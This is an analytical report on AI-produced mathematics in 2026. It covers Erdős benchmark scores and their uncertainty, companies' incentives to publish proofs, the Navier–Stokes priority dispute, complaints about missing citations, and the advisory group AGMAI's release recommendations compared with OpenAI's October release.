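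GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on this test by solving two of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. No other attempt, by Astra or by the four models that scored zero, produced a verified solution for $300 or less.

With a budget of about $550 instead of $300, Astra would have scored 3 of 68, or 4.4%. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software used the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. As a result, Astra's unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572 each. The extra money also allowed Astra to disprove problem 1, at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit.

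Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, with a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* such numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

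| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Successes within $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 0 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 0 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 0 |

Five of 68 conjectures is 7.4%, but that figure counts a conjecture as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. With a single attempt at each, the success rates in the table imply an average of about 3.2 solved conjectures, or 4.7%. The same model can score 3%, 4.7% or 7.4% on the same conjectures, depending on the budget and the number of attempts.

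The extra solutions were expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution under the benchmark's rules. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Much of that was spent on 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, all of which failed.

Requiring Lean probably makes the scores too low as a measure of mathematical ability. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later formal version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it included a derivation of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model could find an argument like that and still run out of money before finishing the code.

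Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, as updated on October 29, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by a human or an AI. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 17 are not a score for any model, because Epoch AI did not control the budgets or the number of tries outside its own test. But Bloom had fixed the list before the release, so OpenAI could not have influenced the choice of problems. He had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The rise to a quarter of his list in two months is good evidence of rapid progress.

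### How much luck is in the score

Suppose a new model solved 5 of the 68 conjectures in its official run. Its score would be 7.4%. The standard error measures how far such a score typically lies from the rate the model would reach on a very large set of similar problems. The variance for one problem is *p*(1 − *p*), so for *n* problems the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.074 × 0.926 / 68) ≈ 0.032,

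or about 3.2 percentage points. Epoch AI draws its error bars one standard error either way, here from about 4.2% to 10.5%. Astra's two solutions have a standard error of about 2 points. The new model's lead of 4.4 points would be only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the difference, about 3.8 points if the errors are independent.

The formula gives a misleading standard error of zero for a model that solves nothing. A model with a 4.3% chance of solving each conjecture would still fail all 68 about one time in twenty. The four models that scored 0% could therefore have had some ability to solve such problems, and one of them could have been as good as Astra.

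Repeating the test might not reveal this kind of error. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, and never solved any other within that limit, so it would probably score 2 of 68 again. The score is uncertain mostly because Bloom could have picked 68 equally good conjectures of which Astra could solve none, or five.

The formula also treats the conjectures as independent, although some are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums, and Bloom accepts that one new insight might conceivably settle all seven. Three others concern how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. A proof that the answer is 5 would also refute the other two, so one discovery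 could add 4.4 points to a score.

With 4,000 problems, luck matters much less. The standard error of OpenAI's 9.3% is about half a percentage point. Whether one counts all groups or only full solutions changes the figure by 3.4 points, so for the October release the definition of success matters far more than sampling error.

### Why scores drift

A benchmark of open problems changes as people and models solve them. The easiest usually go first, so an unchanged model's score falls if testers remove solved problems. Suppose a set has 20 problems that a model solves half the time and 80 that it solves 1% of the time. Its expected score is 10.8%. If testers remove the problems it solved and run the same model again, about 10 of the easier problems and 79 of the harder ones remain, and its expected score falls to 6.5%.

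Keeping the solved problems in the test causes the opposite error, because later models may have trained on the published proofs. A model that had memorised solutions to the 17 solved conjectures, out of 68 in FrontierMath Erdős, would score 25% without proving anything new. This had not happened by October 29, because the training data of every model Epoch AI had tested ended in June or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the conjectures.

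Adamczewski and Bloom propose to drop conjectures solved before a new model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This removes the contamination but also the earlier models' successes. Without the 17 solved conjectures, Astra's official score is 0 of 51, the same as the four models it beat. A new model could then look better than Astra partly because the comparison excludes everything Astra solved. Scores on the smaller set also have a larger standard error.

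*OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of research problems, moves solved problems into a separate set that tests whether a model can rediscover known results. It has moved four problems solved in 2026, including whether ζ(5), the sum of 1/*n*⁵ over all positive whole numbers *n*, is irrational. These problems remain useful, but solving one is weaker evidence of a model's ability, since the model may have seen the answer. A review removed two problems from the separate set, one because its answer was already in the literature and the other because its published solution contained an error.

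First Proof uses new questions to avoid memorised answers, but their difficulty varies between rounds, so a higher score may only mean that the questions were easier. Comparisons are most reliable when models take the same test at about the same time, before anyone has published a solution. Scores from different months are harder to compare, even if the test's name hasn't changed.

### What the scores say about other abilities

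Success on open problems is evidence of general research ability only if the skills involved carry over to other work. Epoch AI suggested in January that they might, because solving a problem that many people have failed to solve requires "research taste", a sense of which approaches are promising, and scientists need that in every field. But it also cautioned that mathematics may resemble chess and Go, in which exact rules made it unusually easy for computers to surpass people.

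Evidence from September suggests a partial link between ability in mathematics and ability in software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164, so a company that chose a model for programming by its mathematics score would have chosen the weaker one. But the gaps are small and both models were strong in both fields, which suggests that much of what makes a model good at one also helps with the other.

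Even within mathematics, these tests cover only part of the work. Epoch AI warns that its Erdős set is not a sample of all fields, though it expects progress on the set to be "at least somewhat correlated" with progress elsewhere. The tests also supply the conjecture, but Litt, an editor of Epoch AI's other set, often finds discovering the right statement much harder than proving it.

Work outside mathematics also often lacks a quick and reliable check. A model working in Lean can learn within minutes that a step fails and try another, thousands of times if the budget allows. A biologist may wait weeks for an experiment and still get an ambiguous answer. High scores on open problems are therefore much better evidence that a model can do tasks with a precise goal and quick feedback, such as designing an algorithm or proving that a program is secure, than that it can choose which experiment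 to run.

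## What companies gain by publishing, and when they publish

Once a test run has produced a theorem, publishing it costs the company little more and shows the strength of a model that nobody outside the company can use. Explaining the proof carefully and citing related work takes much longer and does little more to show the model's strength. A company with these incentives would publish quickly, and its papers would tend to be correct but hard to read. This argument is based partly on the companies' own statements and partly on inference from their behavior.

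### The argument from incentives

The low cost of the August solutions is well documented. The tokens for all ten would have cost about $2,000. OpenAI also used the model to help people prepare the manuscripts and to formalize each argument, which probably saved a lot of staff time. The Navier–Stokes proof cost millions, and OpenAI spent much of that to get the proof rather than to measure the model. But it couldn't recover the money by not publishing, so the cost was no reason to withhold the proof.

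Publishing also gives outsiders a reason to believe a company's claims about its next model, which they cannot run themselves. A Lean proof of a famous theorem is more convincing than the company's word, because outsiders can check it without access to the model, and a company with a weak model would struggle to produce one. OpenAI has said openly that it released the Navier–Stokes result "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models" and to let people know what to expect from upcoming ones.

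OpenAI's decision not to claim the Millennium Prize fits this motive, although the prize was also worth less than the run had cost.

One can infer from the papers that companies neglect exposition because it adds little to the display of capability. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner and one of AGMAI's nine members, complains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) of the papers' "abject levels of scholarship and only minimal presentation effort". In a comment below his post, Jerome Buzzi argues that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested.

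Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's staff did not understand the proof well enough to explain it. Sébastien Bubeck said the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Specialists could have helped if OpenAI had waited for them, but it published three days after the agents found the proof.

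Lack of time only partly explains a poorly written paper, because language models can also help with the writing. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says they make it easy to improve a first draft substantially, and asks companies to do this before release. If a company spent millions of dollars on a proof but did not use a few more hours of computing to add citations and a clear introduction, exposition was probably a low priority.

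### What outsiders learn about unreleased models

Publishing such papers also benefits the public, because they are among the few ways outsiders learn what unreleased models can do. When OpenAI published its ten August results, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had not announced a price or release date for Astra or decided whether to call it GPT-6. The launch also had to go through a federal safety review. But readers of the results knew about a month before the release that the next model could do research mathematics.

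OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and outsiders could easily have taken it for the company's best model. Within a week, OpenAI said that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model that was "significantly more capable" than Astra and had begun training only eleven days earlier. The announcement revealed a gap between OpenAI's public and internal models. A student choosing a thesis topic, or an official deciding how urgently to regulate AI, would want to know about it.

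A published theorem shows that a model can prove results of at least that difficulty, but not what its limit is or how it compares with other models. After the August release, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that outsiders now knew Astra could do real mathematics, but not how far it was ahead of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's own Sol. Willison noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

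Outsiders also have to trust the company about how the model found a proof, because Lean can only confirm the theorem. Bubeck told Levent Alpöge in a message that the internal model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof "with very little human input". Tristan Buckmaster, Alpöge's collaborator, says this turned out not to be true, and OpenAI itself describes staff moving agents between problems and passing ideas from one group to another.

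### Rivals, recruits and investors

There is good evidence that rivalry matters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company tried the Millennium problems because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one, and because "we were curious if ours could do it too". Willison had already seen rivalry in the August release, calling its ten theorems "OpenAI's turn to flex". A few days before that release, Anthropic had announced that Claude had found cryptographic weaknesses, using $100,000 worth of tokens.

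Rivalry may also have determined when Anthropic published its 3-SAT result. The paper appeared eleven days after the model found the core algorithm, at about the same time as OpenAI's. Anthropic may have just finished writing then, but a company has little reason to wait once it learns of a rival's announcement.

The evidence on recruitment is less direct. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University attributes the companies' interest to a belief that general intelligence needs both machine learning and the precision of mathematics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI hosted a day-long meeting of leading mathematicians at its San Francisco offices in early August. Daniel Litt gave a talk there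 called "The End of Mathematics". Impressive theorems probably help a company attract such people, but none of these reports shows that a theorem persuaded anyone to take a job.

The role of investors is even less certain. OpenAI's announcements of August 1, September 8 and October 6 do not mention them. Axios reports that executives presented the Navier–Stokes result on a call with reporters, so OpenAI wanted an audience far beyond specialists in fluid equations. That audience would include investors and customers, but we can only guess whether OpenAI had them in mind.

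### A rumour starts a race

The Navier–Stokes dispute shows how rivalry can decide when a company attempts a problem and when it publishes. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's side, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex extensively. The other dates below come from OpenAI's announcement and later press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
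|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Make their breakthrough | |
| August 28 | | Begins training the new internal model |
| September 1 | | Hears that two Millennium problems have fallen, and starts its run |
| September 2 | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee, according to Bubeck | |
| September 5 | | Agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI | Finishes the Lean check and proposes a coordinated release |
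| September 7 | Publish their own results, with a statement by Buckmaster | |
| September 8 | | Publishes its proof; Bubeck and Altman answer Buckmaster |
| September 9 | | Denies that Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts influenced the system |

The rumour was wrong, because the pair had produced a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force, not in the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI had hurried to match the rumoured solution of a Millennium problem, and it writes that it learned of the mistake only when it contacted the pair, after completing its own proof.

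Even a vague rumour can make an expensive attempt look worthwhile. Suppose being first to solve a Millennium problem is worth $50 million in publicity, and an attempt costs $6.5 million, roughly the estimate for Navier–Stokes at Astra's public price. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 13% (6.5/50). Staff who would have guessed 5% might guess 30% after hearing a rumour that another company's model has succeeded. If coming second is worth only $10 million, the required chance rises to 65%, so the company also has a reason to start at once.

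Willison sees a parallel in computer security. Anil Madhavapeddy had recently argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to find it, because they can set agents to search. Willison asks whether the same is now true of mathematics, so that word of an unpublished solution could lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to be first.

The mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge also rushed, releasing on September 7 what Willison describes as "a hastily published version" of their results. A race to publish can therefore make even people who care about exposition write poorly, and poor writing alone does not prove that an author wanted only publicity.

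### The offers about release and authorship

OpenAI says it contacted the pair to offer a simultaneous release and recognise their priority, when it still believed they had solved Navier–Stokes. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge promised that "all the academic accolades for this historic result" would go to him and Buckmaster. OpenAI also offered to show them its prompts and, later, the proof.

The talks became harder once it was clear that the pair had solved a different problem. Bubeck says the two sides then discussed several options. In one, Buckmaster would be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In another, the pair would get access to OpenAI's internal model and try to close the gap from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves. Altman adds that OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they deserved the prize.

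Alpöge's job at Anthropic complicated this. Bubeck admits saying that it "would be simpler" if Alpöge did not work there. He says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work, and did not know how to give one access to internal technology. He also says the pair had acknowledged using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

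Buckmaster writes that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship". Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge from authorship of his own work. The two may be describing the same proposal, since both statements fit an offer to rewrite OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster, but not Alpöge, as an author. Willison reads the offer this way.

Bubeck also asked Buckmaster why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he meant the risk of going to the press with unfounded accusations, and that he took the remark back immediately. He has apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words". Buckmaster declined both of the offers he describes. No independent body has examined the calls and messages, as The Next Web points out, so the two men's accounts of the calls remain unverified.

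If Altman's list of offers is accurate, it supports the incentive argument. OpenAI was ready to give up publishing first, receiving the prize and being lead author, all of which mathematicians value greatly, and it could still have shown that its model had found the proof. But generosity, or a wish to avoid the dispute that followed, would explain the offers equally well.

### Whether the pair's own Codex use helped OpenAI

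Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Their work could have reached OpenAI's system if staff or agents looked up the drafts during the run, or if OpenAI had trained the model on data from the sessions. Buckmaster asked about both. He writes that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training.

OpenAI denied that anyone had looked up the drafts. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access.

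OpenAI was at first less certain about training. In its September 8 announcement, it said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Training of the new model began thirteen days after the pair's breakthrough, so the dates alone do not exclude the possibility. By default OpenAI does not train on data from enterprise customers, and people with personal accounts can opt out, so the likelihood that the pair's data was used depends largely on which accounts they used.

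A day later the company made a stronger claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes it telling *The New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training. This addresses the most worrying possibility, since those two months include the breakthrough of August 15, but it doesn't cover the earlier part of almost a year's work or anyone else's prompts.

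OpenAI's Euler result differs from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The proofs don't establish whether OpenAI drew on the pair's work, because both sides could have built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster credits them for the ideas he started from, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

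*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model had been trained on the pair's private work. The Next Web suggests that the question could be settled with the agents' logs, details of the pair's accounts, and information on whether OpenAI was allowed to train on their sessions. OpenAI holds much of this information, so a mathematician deciding whether to put a draft into a company's tool has to rely on the company's word.

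### Solutions announced before their release

On September 21, OpenAI announced that the same internal model had solved many more problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives the number as more than 100 long-standing open problems "across most areas of mathematics". The advisory group (AGMAI) describes the September post as announcing "the existence of many results without giving details". OpenAI released the solutions on October 6.

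OpenAI said it published the post because the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians, and it had been discussing how to inform their colleagues so that the field could prepare. Reece (2026), a software developer, read the post as "a good reset" after a Navier–Stokes announcement that OpenAI had rushed. The post also displayed the model's strength without relying on papers.

The post left people working on open problems unsure whether to continue. A doctoral student two years into a problem, for example, could not tell whether OpenAI had a solution, and so risked either wasting another two weeks of work or stopping by mistake. Nobody could check the solutions or build on them. Priority was also unclear, because someone who posted a proof in late September would have had the earlier public date, even if OpenAI's model had found one weeks before.

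OpenAI prompted the creation of AGMAI by approaching some of its future members, and this problem was the group's first task. AGMAI asked mathematicians how the company should release the results, received more than 600 replies, and recommended that companies release significant results "as soon as possible". A company should therefore publish a proof even if it does not yet understand it, and pay for the work of understanding it afterwards.

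Once the papers were out, people could at least see what had happened to their subject. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. He was "stunned" to find the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. In September, before the solutions were published, he could only have guessed that they drew on his work.

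### Reasons to wait or to withhold

Companies also have reasons to withhold some or all of their work, such as keeping their methods secret. In August, OpenAI supplied a narration of the model's thinking for each of its ten solutions. In October, as Leech and colleagues point out, only ten of the 372 results came with prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, although a week earlier AGMAI had asked for both with every result. OpenAI may have left them out to keep its working methods from rivals, though it has not given this as its reason. The effort of collecting the prompts is a less plausible explanation, because OpenAI already had them.

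A company that publishes a theorem can help a rival even if it keeps the prompts private. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a technique from OpenAI's October release and published it about six weeks after that release. His result is more famous than any of OpenAI's own.

Some results could also be dangerous. Much of cryptography relies on problems that nobody can solve quickly, and a fast method for one of them would let an attacker read messages before anyone could replace the broken system. One of OpenAI's August papers concerns the closest vector problem, the task of finding the point of a many-dimensional grid nearest to a given location. Researchers study this problem partly because it is connected to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The paper proves that even approximate answers are hard to compute, so it gives an attacker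 no new method.

Security does not seem to have been a reason to delay the October papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical implications of any of them. But if companies hold back dangerous results, the published ones will understate what models can do in the areas where outsiders most need to know, which would limit the value of such papers as disclosure.

Publishing can also damage a company's reputation. In October 2025 OpenAI staff retracted their claims about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems after public criticism, The Decoder reported. In August 2026 the company's ten results led to the Scientific American headline *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. By late September nearly 8,000 people had endorsed a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Hairer writes that OpenAI's response to this statement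 was the original impetus for AGMAI.

Criticism of this kind gives companies a selfish reason to include citations, which otherwise add little to a display of a model's strength. That reason arises when the lack of citations dominates the discussion, as it did in August. OpenAI's behaviour fits this only partly. It rushed out its Navier–Stokes work a month after the August criticism, but in October it drew on AGMAI's recommendations and promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

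Finally, a company may wait until it has enough results for a single large release. The batch grew from more than 100 solved problems on September 21 to 372 groups of results on October 6, the day of the release. Some papers were so new that there was little time to improve the writing. Among the files that Leech and colleagues link to, one on the zeta function is dated September 30 and one on equations with solutions in fractions is dated October 6.

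A large batch is a stronger display than a few separate papers because it shows that the model can work in many fields, but it is also harder for readers to absorb. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports both excitement and alarm, and experts quoted there expect the upheaval to affect graduate students most. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson notes that many people mocked this sentence, though he wants mathematicians to keep pressing AI companies to behave better.

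### Evidence against the argument

OpenAI did not skimp on exposition for the unit distance result of May 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians before announcing it. Nine of them, including Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and Timothy Gowers, wrote a 19-page companion paper. According to Quanta Magazine, other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. OpenAI's August announcement lists five papers of this kind.

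This can still fit the incentive argument. In May there was no Lean proof, so OpenAI needed experts to vouch for the result, and Gowers's description of it as "a milestone in AI mathematics" was excellent publicity. By August each result came with a Lean certificate, which could establish correctness without the experts. The expert companion paper may have disappeared because it was no longer needed to show what the AI could do.

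The number of results is an equally good explanation. Assigning nine experts to each of the 372 groups in October would have meant more than 3,300 specialist assignments. Even a company that cared deeply about exposition could not have arranged this in a few weeks. It could have done so for Navier–Stokes, a single proof of enormous interest, so the incentive argument better explains OpenAI's haste in that case.

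OpenAI also spends money on things that publicity alone would not require. In August it described a programme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, although this also wins users. In October it promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. Such events would help people understand proofs long after news coverage has ended, when doing so does little to advertise a model. The October announcement gives no sum or dates. AGMAI wants existing non-profit institutions to decide how to spend such money, and OpenAI has not said whether it will let them.

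## What the published papers contain and leave out

The papers AI companies publish after test runs contain full proofs, and many come with Lean code. But the papers often lack a named person who understands the argument, careful citations, a readable explanation, and a record of how the model reached the proof. Mathematicians complained about such gaps after OpenAI's August release. In September AGMAI, the advisory group of nine mathematicians, advised companies on what to publish, and in October OpenAI followed part of that advice.

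### Who answers for a paper

Mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand its argument and answer for all of it, and AGMAI restates this custom. OpenAI accepts only some of these duties. In August it wrote that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. It declined to claim human authorship of the arguments, saying that this would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "genuine human intellectual work".

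Proofs and Prompts collected reactions to the October release from mathematicians including Henry Wilton. He objects to OpenAI's refusal to name authors because he thinks it implies that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour.

Authorship gives credit for ideas and shows readers whom to ask about them. OpenAI is right that putting an employee's name on a model's proof would credit the wrong party. But a company could credit the model and still name someone who has studied the proof and will answer questions about it. Taking responsibility only for correctness is a weaker commitment, because the company would have to withdraw the paper if it was wrong, but nobody there would have to be able to explain the proof.

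Mathematicians who use AI face a stricter standard. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, as summarised by the London Mathematical Society, recommends that individual researchers disclose their use of AI tools and make sure their results are correct. In its August post, OpenAI expresses "deep respect" for the people who signed the declaration.

Companies also publish in different places. OpenAI puts its papers on its own pages. Wilton complains that it does not submit them to journals, which he argues makes it impossible for mathematicians to digest the results. Journals would have struggled with hundreds of submissions at once, but OpenAI could have submitted a few of its most important papers and found people to present them at seminars.

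### The ten results of August

OpenAI's August release consisted of an announcement, a manuscript, Lean proofs and a set of walkthroughs. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript had 249 pages, or about 25 per result, and that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts for a missing step in a proof.

The walkthroughs are the closest the release comes to describing the method. OpenAI called them the model's narration of its thinking process. According to Willison, the model wrote them afterwards, and in them it "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish.

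A later summary of a model's reasoning can help readers learn a proof, but it is weak evidence of how the model found it. Suppose a model tried twenty approaches that failed before one worked. The summary could mention only two of the failures and present the successful approach as the natural choice. Readers would then overestimate the model's judgement, and they would need the original reasoning to correct that impression.

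Even the cost was easy to misunderstand. Willison took OpenAI's $2,000 total for the ten solutions as the amount spent on each.

### The complaint of research misconduct

Within days of the August release, specialists recognised ideas from earlier papers. Scientific American reports that they found inadequately credited ideas in two of the most exciting results.

One of these results concerns sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as tightly as possible. Equal circles can cover at most about 91% of a plane, and equal balls can fill at most about 74% of three-dimensional space. The problem extends to higher dimensions, such as 1,000, where mathematicians look for upper bounds on the percentage of space that any arrangement can fill. OpenAI's paper improved the best known bounds in high dimensions.

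Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as new. He argues that OpenAI effectively plagiarized his research. He calls the company's disregard for earlier work deliberate, "completely systematic" and a sign of research misconduct.

The other result is about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can imitate any finite part of it as accurately as one likes. Mathematicians had long asked whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not.

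Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, was stunned until he read the proof as he would read a human's and saw that its key step drew heavily on two recent papers. He says that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute these ideas in the paper, and he blames "the big PR machine" for how the company announced the result.

His complaint is therefore mainly about the announcement, whereas Miller's is about the paper. OpenAI had said the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result" for at least a decade. Most readers would take this to mean that the subject had been stuck, and the two earlier papers on groups show that it had not. The wording might be defensible if only a partial solution counts as progress. OpenAI later changed the sentence. The website Human Progress reproduces a version that says each result "resolves or makes substantial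 progress on" a long-standing open problem and doesn't mention a decade without progress.

A charge of misconduct usually requires that the author knew a citation was missing or was reckless about it. The public evidence supports carelessness better than intent. A model can use an argument from its training data without any record of its source, as systems in the First Proof test did when they reused Richard Schwartz's labels without citing his paper. Staff who are not specialists in sphere packing might not have recognised Miller's argument. But they had time to ask someone who would, since nothing in the August announcement suggests that a rival was about to publish the same results.

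OpenAI told Scientific American that it was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and planned small updates to the paper that week. Human authors also add missing citations to preprints, so the correction was ordinary practice. A citation added later helps future readers, but few of the people who saw the original announcement will see it.

### How AGMAI came about

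Criticism grew after the Navier–Stokes announcement in September. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed the open letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, according to TechSpot. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, the mathematicians agreed with OpenAI to create an independent group instead and invited others to join.

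The members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They take no payment. Hairer says that the Institute for Advanced Study provides their technical, legal and communications support, and that they have signed nothing that limits their public statements apart from confidentiality requirements.

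AGMAI has no power over any company. Hairer acknowledges that the nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians, that companies can ignore them, and that companies will try to use their statements for publicity. He joined partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor releases if they refused to explain how to make better ones.

His worry about publicity was reasonable. On September 21, OpenAI introduced the group in the same post that announced more than 100 newly solved problems. A reader could easily have assumed that the nine mathematicians had endorsed the results, although their task was to advise on how to release them.

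### What AGMAI recommended

AGMAI published its recommendations on September 29, after surveying mathematicians. It says "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them, meaning they had more support than any alternative, but not necessarily a majority.

The recommendations depend on whether a mathematician fully understands the proof and takes responsibility for it. If so, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians have always done. If not, the company should release the proof in the best form its models can produce, and then support the people who work to understand it.

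For proofs that nobody understands, AGMAI asks companies to search the literature and cite the papers that introduced related ideas, even if the model derived those ideas independently. Under this rule, the company would have owed Miller a citation whether the model reproduced his argument or derived it independently, so there would have been no need to dispute intent.

AGMAI also says the model should rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, and avoid "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". It accepts that current models may not write as well as a good human author, but says companies should still try.

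The papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each paper should have a permanent identifier, so that citations keep working, and the repository should record every change. AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment publicly, so that they can point out errors or missing citations.

Companies should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. AGMAI also encourages them to release the model's first, unedited output. Comparing it with the final paper would show how much people or later runs of the model added to the argument.

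As far as possible, companies should formalize each proof and include a challenge file for the checking program Comparator. If this would take too long, they should state which parts they have formalized. They should explain how AI came to be used on each problem. For a large release, they should say how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

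AGMAI asks companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing and to help pay for the work of understanding them. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are.

### The October release against the list

OpenAI published its own release on October 6, a week after these recommendations. It wrote that it had drawn on them, and it adopted several. It rejected AGMAI's first request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models.

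*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counted 722 manuscripts the day after the release, and *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) gave 719 two days later. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers in between, which most likely explains the difference.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cite related ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | Partly, by its own account |
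| Write conventional, readable papers | Published papers of very uneven quality | Partly |
| Use an independent repository | Used its own GitHub repository; said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives | No |
| Record changes to papers | Kept every earlier version public | Yes |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" | No |
| Publish prompts and summarised reasoning for every result | Published them for 10 of 372 results | Mostly no |
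| Give time and cost for every result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | Partly |
| Formalize proofs and state what is formalized | Published Lean code for many results; warned that others could have issues | Partly |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Gave no selection rule in its announcement | Apparently not |
| Report failures on comparable problems | Said the model had tried about 4,000 problems | Mostly |
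| Fund human understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without naming a sum | Promised |

A repository run by OpenAI is less of a problem if the company keeps every version, but OpenAI can still change the rules or close the repository, which is why AGMAI wanted somebody else to run it. Constantin reports that each paper also has its own citation block, a ready-made reference that other authors can copy. These blocks help people cite OpenAI's papers, but not the earlier work on which those papers depend.

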